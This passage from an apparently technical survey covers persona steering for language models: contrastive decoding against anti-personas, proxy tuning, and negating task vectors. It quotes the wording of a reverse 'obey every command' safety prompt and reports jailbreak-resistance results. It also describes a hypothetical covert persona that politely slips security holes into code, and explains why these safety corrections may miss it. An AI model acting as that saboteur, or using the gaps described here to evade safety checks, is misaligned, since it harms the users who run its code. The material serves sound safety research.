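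Contrast also strengthened opinions and personality traits. One benchmark uses short persona statements to shift a model's answers about politics, ethics, risk and personality. With a single statement, the smallest Qwen model's score rose from 0.60 to 0.73 at b = 2, on a scale that runs to about 1. For instructions that only set the format or length of an answer, all five models were more accurate at b = 1 than with no contrast, by about 3 points on average, but at b = 2 four of them were less accurate than with no contrast. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with b between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only for characters that conflict with the assistant's training.

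### Subtracting a reversed safety prompt

Two years earlier, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, had used contrasting prompts to strengthen the assistant itself. ROSE stands for reverse prompt contrastive decoding. Its expert follows a standard safety prompt describing a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. Its anti-persona is the same model with a prompt that calls it flattering, disrespectful and dishonest and says it must obey every command, whatever the moral or legal limits. The formula is

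new logits = z(safety prompt) − c × z(reverse prompt)

This is the form that did so much damage in Hu and colleagues' experiment. But Zhong and colleagues always chose the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, which makes the formula much safer. For any c below 1, it can be rewritten as

(1 − c) × [z(safety prompt) + b × (z(safety prompt) − z(reverse prompt))], with b = c / (1 − c)

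The factor in front shrinks all the gaps between scores by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which token comes first. The setting for written answers, c = 0.5, therefore picks the same tokens as system prompt strength at b = 1. The setting for multiple-choice questions, c = 0.7, corresponds to b of about 2.3. Above c = 1, the formula penalises tokens that both prompts favour, and Zhong and colleagues found that performance fell at c = 1.1.

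They tested ROSE mainly on early chat models such as Alpaca, a version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, and used ChatGPT to judge whether replies were harmful. On a set of 1,960 harmful questions, the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca gave safe replies to 60 percent with the safety prompt alone and 74 percent with ROSE. When it followed the reverse prompt, 26 percent of its replies were safe. ROSE didn't reduce helpfulness in their tests. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca's win rate on general requests increased from 37 to 43 percent, and its MMLU score hardly changed.

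Subtracting a character with no obvious connection to safety gave nearly half the benefit of subtracting the dishonest one. Zhong and colleagues also tried a nonsense prompt about a "pineapple-scented juggler". Averaged over three sets of multiple-choice safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca scored 61.8 percent with the safety prompt alone, 62.6 when they subtracted the juggler and 63.6 when they subtracted the dishonest assistant. Subtracting any irrelevant prompt probably strengthens the safety prompt's influence, much as system prompt strength does. But the choice of comparison still matters, because subtracting a run with no system prompt lowered the average to 60.0.

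Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later improved the prompts in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* by replacing the words of both with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that training can adjust directly. They trained one to make the model refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply, using 600 sample replies to 200 requests. Training took less than three minutes per model and left the model's weights unchanged. For a version of Llama 2 trained without safety examples, the average share of harmless replies across five tests was 50 percent with an ordinary safety prompt, 84 percent after subtracting a handwritten opposite prompt and 92 percent with the trained pair. For Vicuna-13B, both kinds of subtraction raised the share from 92 to 97 percent.

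ROSE remains a common baseline, but its results on newer models vary widely. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TERM* that it raised the average share of adversarial prompts resisted from 38 to 80 percent on Llama 3.1, from 41 to 45 percent on Qwen2.5 and from 30 to 51 percent on Gemma 2. With ROSE, refusals of harmless requests rose by about 4 points on Llama and Gemma and fell by 2 on Qwen.

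This contrast can also suppress characters that a developer wants. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) compared ways to keep models safe while teaching them to role-play. ROSE kept them the safest of the methods tested, but their role-play improved only about half as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) identifies a related problem with refusals. Some methods add a refusing character's scores to make a model safer, and others subtract them to stop it refusing harmless requests. A fixed formula applies the same correction to every request, so it can't do both.

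### Specifying the wanted character as well

Zhao and colleagues' experiments also show that subtracting an anti-persona can achieve little without a good expert. In one test, Llama 2 without safety training gave harmless replies to 52 percent of requests when it had an ordinary safety prompt. Subtracting the trained harmful prompt raised the figure to 82 percent. When they subtracted the same harmful prompt from the model with no safety prompt, only 18 percent of the replies were harmless. A model without safety training tends to comply whether or not it has the harmful prompt, so compliance mostly cancels in the subtraction, and nothing else in the formula makes a refusal likely.

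A bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology makes the comparison more directly. Trache (2026), in *STEER-Away*, ran Llama 3.1 8B with its normal prompt and added one of two corrections:

- anti-expert only: b × (z of the normal prompt − z of the anti-expert)
- expert minus anti-expert: b × (z of the expert − z of the anti-expert)

The anti-expert's prompt describes an assistant whose answers are often hostile and demeaning, and the expert's prompt describes a careful, respectful one. Trache wrote versions of both prompts for six kinds of toxicity, including insults, threats and profanity, and chose among them based on what each user seemed to dislike most. The second correction runs the model three times for each token.

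The aim was to match each user's taste, so the target was an answer the user had accepted in an earlier study. An automatic classifier scored the new answer and the accepted one for the six kinds of toxicity, and Trache measured the average gap between the scores. At b = 2.2, the strongest setting, anti-expert-only steering reduced the gap by 9.6 percent and expert-minus-anti-expert steering reduced it by 12.7 percent, though these figures varied considerably with the sample of prompts. The two methods differed more clearly in their effect on general knowledge. The model's MMLU score fell from 70.6 percent to 68.5 percent with the anti-expert alone and to 70.2 percent with both the expert and the anti-expert.

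The expert probably helps because its prompt is so similar to the anti-expert's. Both describe an assistant's manner, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effects of merely having such a description, as with the two sets of comments in *DExperts*. Subtracting the anti-expert from the normal prompt leaves those effects in.

At b = 0.25, both corrections widened the gap, by 15.3 and 8.7 percent. Trache suggests that the signal was too weak to overcome the model's usual preferences, but a weak signal should leave the gap about the same. Random variation between samples could explain some of the increase. Until someone repeats the test with more prompts, a developer shouldn't assume that a little steering is harmless.

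### Strengthening villains

Role-playing applications sometimes have the opposite problem, where the assistant character keeps intruding on other roles. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 211 characters, half of them moral and half immoral, and had five models play them in scenes with several characters. GPT-4o scored the performances. Scores differed little between famous and newly invented characters or between profile formats, but every model scored 6 to 9 points lower on immoral characters than on moral ones.

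Preference training made this worse. Jun and colleagues compared an Olmo model before and after this training. The model's faithfulness to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7 points, while its faithfulness to immoral ones fell from 13.4 to 7.0. The immoral characters were harder to play even before the training, perhaps because their profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, so the training can't explain the whole difference.

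Their remedy, field-aware contrastive decoding, uses the system prompt strength formula with a negative prompt built from the character's own profile. Each profile has 28 fields, such as goals, morality and extraversion. The expert's prompt contains the full profile. The negative prompt, which goes to the anti-expert, contains the same profile without the fields that a classifier has marked as immoral. If too few fields remain, the software adds some that are less sensitive to morality, such as extraversion. Most of the character then cancels out, and the contrast strengthens the immoral parts, which the assistant's training tends to weaken.

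At b = 1, the faithfulness score for immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 with Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 with Mistral-Small. The score for moral characters rose 2.5 points with Qwen3-8B and fell 0.9 with Mistral-Small. The overall quality of the immoral performances rose by about 3 to 4 points. A safety classifier flagged roughly twice as many replies, but still less than 0.7 percent of the immoral characters' lines.

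Most of the improvement depended on the choice of negative prompt. With Qwen3-8B, immoral performances scored 18.9 overall without contrast and 22.6 with the full method. The score was 18.4 when the negative prompt kept only basic personal details and 19.2 when Jun and colleagues removed fields at random. A negative prompt close to the wanted character gives a more precise contrast than a generic one, provided it differs in the right places.

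### When the model plays the anti-persona badly

Jun and colleagues' results suggest that subtracting a villain persona from an assistant may not work well. A prompted anti-persona is limited to what the model writes under that prompt, and a model with thorough safety training may write a poor villain. If the villain sounds almost like the assistant, the two sets of logits nearly match and the subtraction has very little effect.

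It could also do harm. Suppose the assistant would refuse a user's dangerous request with probability 0.90. The villain's prompt might make the model more suspicious, so that it refuses with probability 0.95. At b = 1, the weight of refusing is 0.90² / 0.95, or about 0.85, and the weight of complying is 0.10² / 0.05 = 0.20. After rescaling, the chance of complying rises from 10 to 19 percent, because the formula suppresses whatever the villain's prompt makes more likely, including refusal.

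Zhong and colleagues found that ROSE tended to improve a model's safety score more when following the reverse prompt lowered that score more. On one set of multiple-choice questions, ROSE added 3.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca but only 0.6 for InternLM-chat and 0.1 for Qwen-chat, both of which had been through preference training. Those two models already scored above 85 percent, so they had less room to improve. Llama 2's chat version had also been through preference training but started at 76 percent, and it gained as much as Alpaca, so safety training doesn't always make the anti-persona useless.

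In Dang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 resisted about the same share of adversarial prompts without ROSE. With ROSE, Qwen2.5 gained 4 points and Llama 3.1 gained 42, so limited room for improvement can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5 may have played the dishonest assistant less convincingly, but Dang and colleagues didn't report how either model behaved under the reverse prompt alone.

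The anti-persona may also fade during a reply. Both runs continue the same text, so once the assistant has written a few polite sentences, the villain's run must continue from them. On the persona selection account, those sentences are evidence that the speaker is polite, which weakens the effect of the villain's prompt. The contrast would then be strongest at the start, where a model usually either refuses or complies, and weaker by the time a long answer turned harmful halfway through. None of these experiments measured how the contrast changes during a reply.

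A developer can get a more convincing villain by training the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did, or by running the villain's prompt on a version of the model that no longer refuses, as Hu and colleagues did. Jun and colleagues' comparison suggests a third option, using a copy of the model saved before preference training, which should play immoral characters more faithfully. The last two options require a second model, so the subtraction may include differences between the models that have nothing to do with character.

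Making a model better at playing characters doesn't help with characters that nobody thought to describe. The reverse prompt in ROSE evokes an assistant that is openly rude and dishonest. It would probably do little against a residual persona that is courteous and accurate but occasionally inserts a security hole into a program, because on most tokens that persona writes like the wanted assistant. A developer who knew about the residual persona could write a prompt for it. Otherwise, the developer could still strengthen the wanted persona by contrasting its prompt with the default prompt, but this would suppress the residual persona's habits only where they happened to differ from what the wanted persona's prompt brings out.

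## How do proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning carry a persona from a small model to a large one?

Fine-tuning a persona into a small model is cheap. Doing the same to a model with 70 billion parameters takes far more hardware, and outsiders can't do it at all if the developer keeps the weights private. Emulated fine-tuning leaves the large model untrained. It runs a small model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and adds the difference between their predictions to those of a large base model:

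log p(token) = log p_large base + (log p_small tuned − log p_small base) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The large model is meant to contribute its knowledge, and the small pair the change in character. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derived the method from reinforcement learning. A few months later, *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the same operation under the name proxy tuning.

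### From a reward to a difference in predictions

The derivation treats fine-tuning as a search for replies that earn a high reward. Suppose a function r(x, y) scores how well a reply y to a prompt x fits the wanted persona. A model trained only to maximise this score might repeat a few odd replies that happen to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the base model:

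average of r(x, y) − β × KL(tuned model, base model)

The KL divergence is the average of log p_tuned − log p_base over the tuned model's replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has a known formula:

p_tuned(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the rest of the right-hand side over all possible replies. With β = 1, if one reply scores 2 points more than another, the formula multiplies its probability by a factor about 7.4 times as large.

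The same formula can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × (log p_tuned − log p_base) + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which replies the reward favours. The rest is called the implicit reward. Every fine-tuned model has one, even if its developers never used a reward, because anyone with both models can compute the log-ratio.

So far this only rewrites what fine-tuning did to one model. The step that makes the method useful is to keep the small model's implicit reward but replace the small base model in the penalty with a large one. The best model under the new objective is

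p_emulated(y | x) = p_large base(y | x) × p_small tuned(y | x) / p_small base(y | x) / Z(x)

Emulation would match real fine-tuning exactly if training at both sizes reached the optimum for the same reward and penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning on example replies doesn't guarantee a match. Suppose a pirate persona opens 40 percent of its training replies with "Ahoy", while the small base model opens 1 percent of its replies that way and the large one 4 percent. Fine-tuning either model directly should bring it close to 40 percent. Emulation multiplies the large model's 4 percent by 40, the small model's increase, which gives 73 percent after rescaling. It would therefore exaggerate the persona's habits that are more common in the large base model than in the small one, and understate those that are less common.

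Nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible reply, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to each token separately and rescale over the vocabulary each time. If the two base models are identical, this gives the same result as reweighting whole replies. Otherwise it is an approximation, because the score for a token doesn't reflect how the large model is likely to continue after it. The method could therefore begin a sentence in character that the large model tends to finish out of character.

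### Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The small tuned model answers with a place but is unreliable about which one. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth as well as to two cities. The large base model has the facts right but doesn't keep to the question. The probabilities in this table are invented:

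| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Small tuned / small base | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1955" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| "Paris" | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 0.83 |
| A wrong city | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 2.12 | 0.14 |

Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.024, 0.63 and 0.106, and dividing these by their total of 0.76 gives the last column. The large base model's most probable token is the year and the small tuned model's is the wrong city, but the combination gives the correct answer, Paris, a probability of 83 percent.

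Proxy tuning writes the same calculation with logits:

new logits = z of the large base + b × (z of the small tuned − z of the small base)

Liu and colleagues set the contrast strength b to 1 in their main experiments. As in contrastive decoding, using logits instead of log-probabilities doesn't change the result. Proxy tuning uses the formula from *DExperts*, an earlier paper led by Liu, with small models as the expert and anti-expert.

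When b = 1, the combined logits also equal the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the large and small base models' logits. Seen this way, the method starts with a small model that already has the persona and adds the change in predictions from using a larger base model.

### What the first experiments found

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three families of open models (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon), with base models from 7 to 180 billion parameters. They used 256 prompts from a set of everyday requests and 256 from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. The researchers rescaled each result so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

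Combining a large base model with small-scale fine-tuning produced nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. The reverse combination, a small base model with large-scale fine-tuning, mostly improved helpfulness. This suggests that a persona carried to a large model gains much of that model's knowledge but keeps a manner closer to the small assistant's.

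In one of their examples, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant answered a question about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower. Adding the large base model's influence strongly changed the probabilities at a digit of the calorie figure and at the word "weight", but hardly changed them in the friendly greeting or the closing offer of more help.

Mitchell and colleagues also mixed two implicit rewards. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined the two log-ratios using weights that summed to 1. Changing the weights shifted the replies smoothly between the two aims without more training. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion-parameter one gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

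Liu and colleagues tested proxy tuning on established benchmarks, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 as the expert and its base model as the anti-expert. The table gives percentages, and higher is better except on ToxiGen.

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm: win rate on open-ended requests | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
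| GSM: school maths problems solved | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen: toxic continuations | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA: multiple-choice accuracy | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA: written answers both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy tuning closed 88 percent of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its directly tuned chat version. This overstates the method's strength, because the base model barely responds to requests and the small chat model alone closes about 76 percent of the gap. In maths, where the large model has a much larger advantage over the small one, the proxy-tuned model solved 32.0 percent of the problems and the directly tuned model solved 51.8 percent.

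The large base model still improved on the small expert in every test where improvement was possible. In the written answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model did better than the directly tuned one. Its answers were truthful more often (92.3 percent against 85.8) but informative slightly less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights unchanged may preserve knowledge that direct fine-tuning damages.

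On TruthfulQA, the words that proxy tuning promoted in the 13-billion-parameter model included "Here", "Additionally" and "provide", mostly in phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "is a common myth". In the maths answers, it raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and by only 0.056 on the right, where it writes the result. Both findings fit the idea that the small pair of models mainly transfers a style and a way of approaching problems.

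The transfer can include habits that the large model would almost never show alone. When the expert had learned to put its final answer after four hash signs, more than 99.7 percent of the proxy-tuned models' answers did the same. A persona's catchphrase or unusual layout should carry over easily. Increasing the contrast strength b also exaggerated the assistant's caution. Answers to TruthfulQA became steadily more truthful as b rose to 2, but were most informative at 0.4, because the model declined to answer more often at higher strengths.

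### What the toxicity test shows about suppression

ToxiGen comes closest to testing whether the method can suppress an unwanted persona. Each prompt is a list of hateful statements about one of 14 demographic groups, with a request to complete it. Liu and colleagues used 200 prompts per group and a classifier to detect toxic continuations. A base model usually continues the list as a bigoted writer would, so 67.4 percent of the 70-billion-parameter model's continuations were toxic. Adding the small assistant's offset reduced that share to zero. In one example, the offset changes the 13-billion-parameter model's reply to a refusal to promote discriminatory beliefs about disabled people.

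This is good evidence that a small pair of models can overcome a character that the prompt strongly evokes in a model ten times as large. The offset changed the large model's first choice for 24.6 percent of the tokens in these replies, compared with 13.5 to 18 percent in the other tests. Its influence was greatest at the start of a reply. On the persona selection account, a few words of refusal should also make the large model itself more likely to continue as someone who refuses. But the offset is still needed after those first words. Liu and colleagues found that using it only for the first few tokens had limited success, because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

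The zero in the table may partly reflect how the test was run. Liu and colleagues always took the most probable token, so a hateful word with a 30 percent chance would never have appeared if a polite one had 60 percent. An application that draws tokens at random would sometimes produce it. The software also stopped each reply at the first line break, so the score didn't cover any toxic text that might have come on a later line.

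The small chat model also scored zero on its own, so none of the prompts tested what happens when the expert slips into the unwanted character. An adversarial prompt could try to cause this, or to evoke the character in the large model strongly enough to outweigh the offset. The chat expert received the list inside the markers it had learned to treat as a user's instruction, while the two base models received plain text. Some of the offset therefore comes from this difference in format rather than from fine-tuning.

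ToxiGen also tests for a character that is obvious in every line it writes, so it gives no information about a polite persona with harmful aims. The offset suppresses this character rather than removing it, and without the offset the model goes back to continuing two thirds of the lists with hateful text.

### Access to the large model

Proxy tuning needs the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, and many commercial services have provided much less. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the service returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens and could not continue a partly written reply. They could therefore test only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. A small, much weaker expert trained on recent news articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. This result does not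 show that the method can carry a persona with such limited access, because expressing a persona takes more than one token.

Querying the large model can also be expensive. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) reduces the number of queries by fitting a Gaussian process to the large model's responses. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates values between known points, so its estimates can replace most direct queries during adaptation.

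The models normally have to share a vocabulary too, but two studies from 2025 relax this requirement. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) matches each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary, which needs to be done only once for each pair of models. With this mapping, a small model from the Qwen family improved the maths performance of large models from three other families by as much as 25.9 percentage points.

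Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid the need for a mapping by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text. For each possible next byte, their software adds up the probabilities of all the valid token sequences that would produce it. Any two models then make predictions about the same 256 possibilities. They used a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters to steer the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

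| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | Small expert alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2: win rate on open-ended requests | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K: school maths problems solved | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU: general knowledge and reasoning | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The combination was much better than either model at maths and general knowledge, but no better than the small expert at satisfying open-ended requests. This agrees with Mitchell and colleagues' finding that the large base model mostly adds accuracy. However, generating text byte by byte is slower, since the average token in Hayase and colleagues' English text was about 4.5 characters long.

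### The cost of running several models

Generating each token requires running the large model and both small ones. When Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, proxy tuning took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters and 1.5 times as long at 70 billion, where the small models account for less of the computation. A trial version that ran the three models at the same time on three graphics processors was about as fast as the directly tuned model.

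Speculative decoding also reduces the delay. The small tuned model writes several tokens by itself, and the two base models then process the whole block in one run each. The software keeps the tokens before the first one that the full formula would have chosen differently, then continues from there. The small tuned model usually agrees with the full formula, so most of the block is kept. With blocks of eight tokens, Mitchell and colleagues increased the speed on the forum questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the text. The 70-billion-parameter model alone produced 9.3 tokens per second.

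Emulated fine-tuning computes its reward from the difference between two small models. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single model to output the reward directly. This reward model starts as a copy of the small base model. For each training example, the software adds the reward model's output to the log-probabilities of the unchanged small base model and applies softmax. Training adjusts only the reward model, so that the combined prediction gives the correct next token a higher probability. Afterwards, a developer can add the reward model's output to the predictions of any base model with the same vocabulary.

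| Average time per token, in milliseconds | Large base alone | Emulated fine-tuning | Portable reward tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, from 7B to 13B | 26.0 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3, from 1B to 8B | 17.1 | 24.4 | 22.7 |

For the Llama 2 pair, the extra time fell from 53 percent to 7 percent. Accuracy on maths and instruction following was comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning. Training takes somewhat longer, because both the base model and the reward model have to run. When Chijiwa and colleagues trained image models, each step took 21 to 30 percent longer than in ordinary fine-tuning.

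The method is designed for developers who regularly replace their base model with a newer one. If the new base model's predictions are close to the old one's, the combined model's predictions will provably be close as well, provided no single reward is extreme. A developer could in principle train a persona once as a reward model and keep it through several upgrades, although the experiments transferred general instruction-following rather than a particular character.

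### When the small expert is wrong

The small pair's offset includes the small expert's mistakes. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the small tuned model did not strongly favor any city, so the large model's probabilities decided the answer. Suppose fine-tuning had instead led the small model to give the wrong city a probability of 0.93 and Paris 0.05. The ratios would be 3.72 and 0.2, and the combination would give the wrong city 66 percent, even though the large base model gives Paris seven times the wrong city's probability.

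Liu and colleagues found a related limit in programming tests. Their expert, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in Python, had a 68.9 percent chance of solving a problem from one benchmark within ten attempts. Using it to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model raised this only to 70.7 percent. On a second benchmark, the combination scored 50.6 percent, below the expert's 53.6 percent. Tuning the large model directly gave 89.2 and 67.6 percent on the two benchmarks. Chijiwa and colleagues found that the programming scores of Falcon 3 models with 7 and 10 billion parameters fell below those of the untuned models. The small model had learned little about programming during training, and they think its rewards acted as noise.

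Style carries over in the same way, including unwanted parts. In *CoSteer* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters guided one with 8 billion in writing for a particular user. GPT-4o rated the resulting text as more personal (7.73, up from 7.13) but worse overall (7.29, down from 7.69). The researchers attribute the weaker results on long texts to the small model's tendency to produce short text.

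Training the small expert as part of the combination can reduce these problems. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning* describes one such method, consistent proxy tuning, as a 2024 refinement. This method keeps the large model and the small base model fixed and trains only the expert, correcting it based on the three models' combined output.

Zhang and colleagues used preference training instead. They wanted to use a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give a 32-billion-parameter base model the habits of a reasoning model, such as checking its work and going back to correct mistakes. Without further training, the combination raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 35.0 to 42.5 percent. But the combined model sometimes reported contradictions that weren't there, or failed to recover from a wrong assumption.

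They then trained the small model on 10,000 pairs of solutions in which one model was right and the other wrong. Some pairs trained it to correct the large model's errors, and the rest trained it to prefer the large model's correct solutions to its own incorrect ones. This raised accuracy on one maths competition from 62.2 to 63.7 percent. Without the second kind of pair, accuracy dropped to 57.2 percent. The pairs were all about maths, and programming performance fell slightly. A developer carrying over a persona could build similar pairs from cases where the small model breaks character or gets a fact wrong and the large one does not.

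The large base model also contributes its own tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama and Gemma base models by treating the difference between their log-probabilities as an implicit reward. The two families differed in how much they favoured words related to agency, such as achievement, over words related to communion, such as belonging. The same difference appeared in their instruction-tuned versions and in reward models built from them. A persona trained on a small Llama model might therefore express somewhat different values when a Gemma model supplies the base predictions.

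Ratios for very improbable tokens were also misleading in this comparison. Mitchell and colleagues tested a milder safeguard than the plausibility constraint, ignoring the large model's influence on tokens outside the small tuned model's most probable 95 percent. This reduced factual errors only slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter cutoffs increased errors.

### Carrying characters other than the assistant

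Most of these experiments transferred a general assistant or a skill. The closest evidence for personality traits comes from *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used small experts to generate 100,000 short dialogues with high or low levels of five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The experts were versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on about 846,000 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' personality scores. A classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80.4 percent of the experts' posts, compared with 59.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini prompted with a description of the trait.

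That comparison tested the experts' posts, not the dialogues, so it doesn't show how well the traits carried over to another model. The formula was also different. It added the expert's logits to the base model's without subtracting an anti-expert's, so along with the trait it also added everything else the expert had learned, including the style of a Facebook post.

*CoSteer* avoids fine-tuning by running the same small model with and without a description of the user, then using the difference between its predictions to steer a large model that never receives the description. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters steered one with 7 billion, the large model's score for personal writing rose from 7.63 to 8.50, close to the 8.60 it scored when it was given the description directly. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters still raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score for personal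 writing from 8.22 to 8.56, but hardly changed how well the larger model followed simple preferences such as being creative or concise. Replacing the description of the user with a description of a character would carry over a persona without any training, but only as well as the small model could portray it.

However a developer builds the small pair, it can only suppress characters that the small models can distinguish. In the earlier example, the saboteur slips a security hole into half of all programs, while the conscientious assistant does so by accident once in a thousand. If the large base model gives the saboteur a 2 percent share, it will write the hole in about 1.1 percent of programs. If the hole is too subtle for a small model, the small tuned and small base models will give the safe and unsafe lines the same relative probabilities. The offset then doesn't change the relative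 probabilities of those lines in the large base model, so the rate stays at about 1.1 percent even when the surrounding conversation is polite. Fine-tuning the large model directly on secure code could bring the rate closer to one in a thousand, because the large model can represent the difference.

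## Does subtracting a character's weights remove the character?

The decoding methods require running the model several times for every token, and the unwanted character returns as soon as the correction stops. A developer who has the model's weights can try to build the correction into them instead. Developers usually fine-tune a copy of the model toward the unwanted character, record how each weight changed, and make the opposite change to the original model. This can make the character's traits much rarer, but how cleanly it does so depends on how the developer trained the copy.

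### Task vectors and negation

A developer applies a task vector, the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning, with

new weights = original weights + s × task vector

where s is the scaling coefficient. At s = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model. At s = 0.5 every weight stops halfway, and at s = 2 every weight moves twice as far as it did in training. Negation uses a negative s, so at s = −1 every weight moves just as far in the opposite direction. With a LoRA adapter, the developer only has to multiply the adapter's weight change by s.

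Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned copy would restore the original model. Negation instead subtracts it from the original, which gives weights that no training produced. Only experiments can show whether the resulting model behaves like the villain's opposite.

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022 and tested subtracting one on much the same problem as *DExperts*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which made 57 percent of its outputs toxic, and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights. This reduced the original model's toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead lowered toxic outputs only to 1.8 percent.

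### When subtracting weights resembles subtracting logits

Take one possible next token, and let z(s) be its logit when the scaling coefficient is s. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, then

z(s) ≈ z(0) + s × a

This is the approximation that Ichinose and colleagues used, with a as the sum of each weight's change times its effect on the logit. Setting s = 1 shows that a is roughly the fine-tuned model's logit minus the original's, so

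z(s) ≈ z(0) + s × (z(1) − z(0))

This is the formula for contrastive decoding. A scaling coefficient of 1 + b corresponds to contrast strength b, with the original model as the anti-expert. At s = −1, the right-hand side becomes z(0) + (z(0) − z(1)), which subtracts the fine-tuned villain as an anti-persona at a contrast strength of 1. For small changes, negation therefore has nearly the same effect as running both models and subtracting their logits. Like logit subtraction, it also reverses everything else that the villain's training changed. It has no built-in plausibility constraint.

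Larger changes to the weights need a second term:

z(s) ≈ z(0) + s × a + s² × c

The number c describes how the changed weights act together, such as when a change in an early layer alters the input to the changed weights in a later layer. Because s is squared, the second term is the same whether the developer adds or subtracts the vector. Suppose a = 0.5 and c = −1 for the word "glad". Adding the vector lowers the word's logit by 0.5, and subtracting it lowers the logit by 1.5. Subtracting the two models' logits would have raised it by 0.5. Doubling the scaling coefficient quadruples the second term, so the result resembles decoding less as the correction gets stronger.

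A project on personality adapters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model offers evidence about both terms. Its page *Scoring training data* compares the first-order prediction with measured changes in the log-probability of replies after tiny steps in the weights, and reports a correlation of 0.9999992. This confirms the calculation, but a whole adapter is a much larger step.

At that size, adding and subtracting changed the model by different amounts. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft from the same project, describes moving the model along directions built from 134 trait adapters and having a judge model rate its replies on a seven-point scale. Subtracting a direction associated with competence lowered the matching score by 3.5 points, but adding it raised the score by only 0.7. For arousal, the changes were −0.6 and +1.5. The original model already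 scored 5.7 for conscientiousness, so competence had little room to rise. That doesn't explain why subtracting any of the five directions lowered both conscientiousness and intellect, which looks more like general damage.

Arithmetic on weights also requires models with a common origin. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network's hidden units can appear in any order without affecting what the network computes. If two developers train the same architecture from scratch, unit 12 in one model has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other, so subtracting their weights gives a meaningless result. Fine-tuning from a shared starting model mostly preserves the order. Emulated fine-tuning can use a small model's predictions to correct a large model, but the small model's task vector can't be added to the large model's weights because it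 has a different number of entries.

The theory in Song and Zheng's survey is mostly about averaging models. If two models are fine-tuned from the same starting point, their average performs worse than they do by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between their weights. This guarantee doesn't cover negation, because negation produces a model outside the region between the two.

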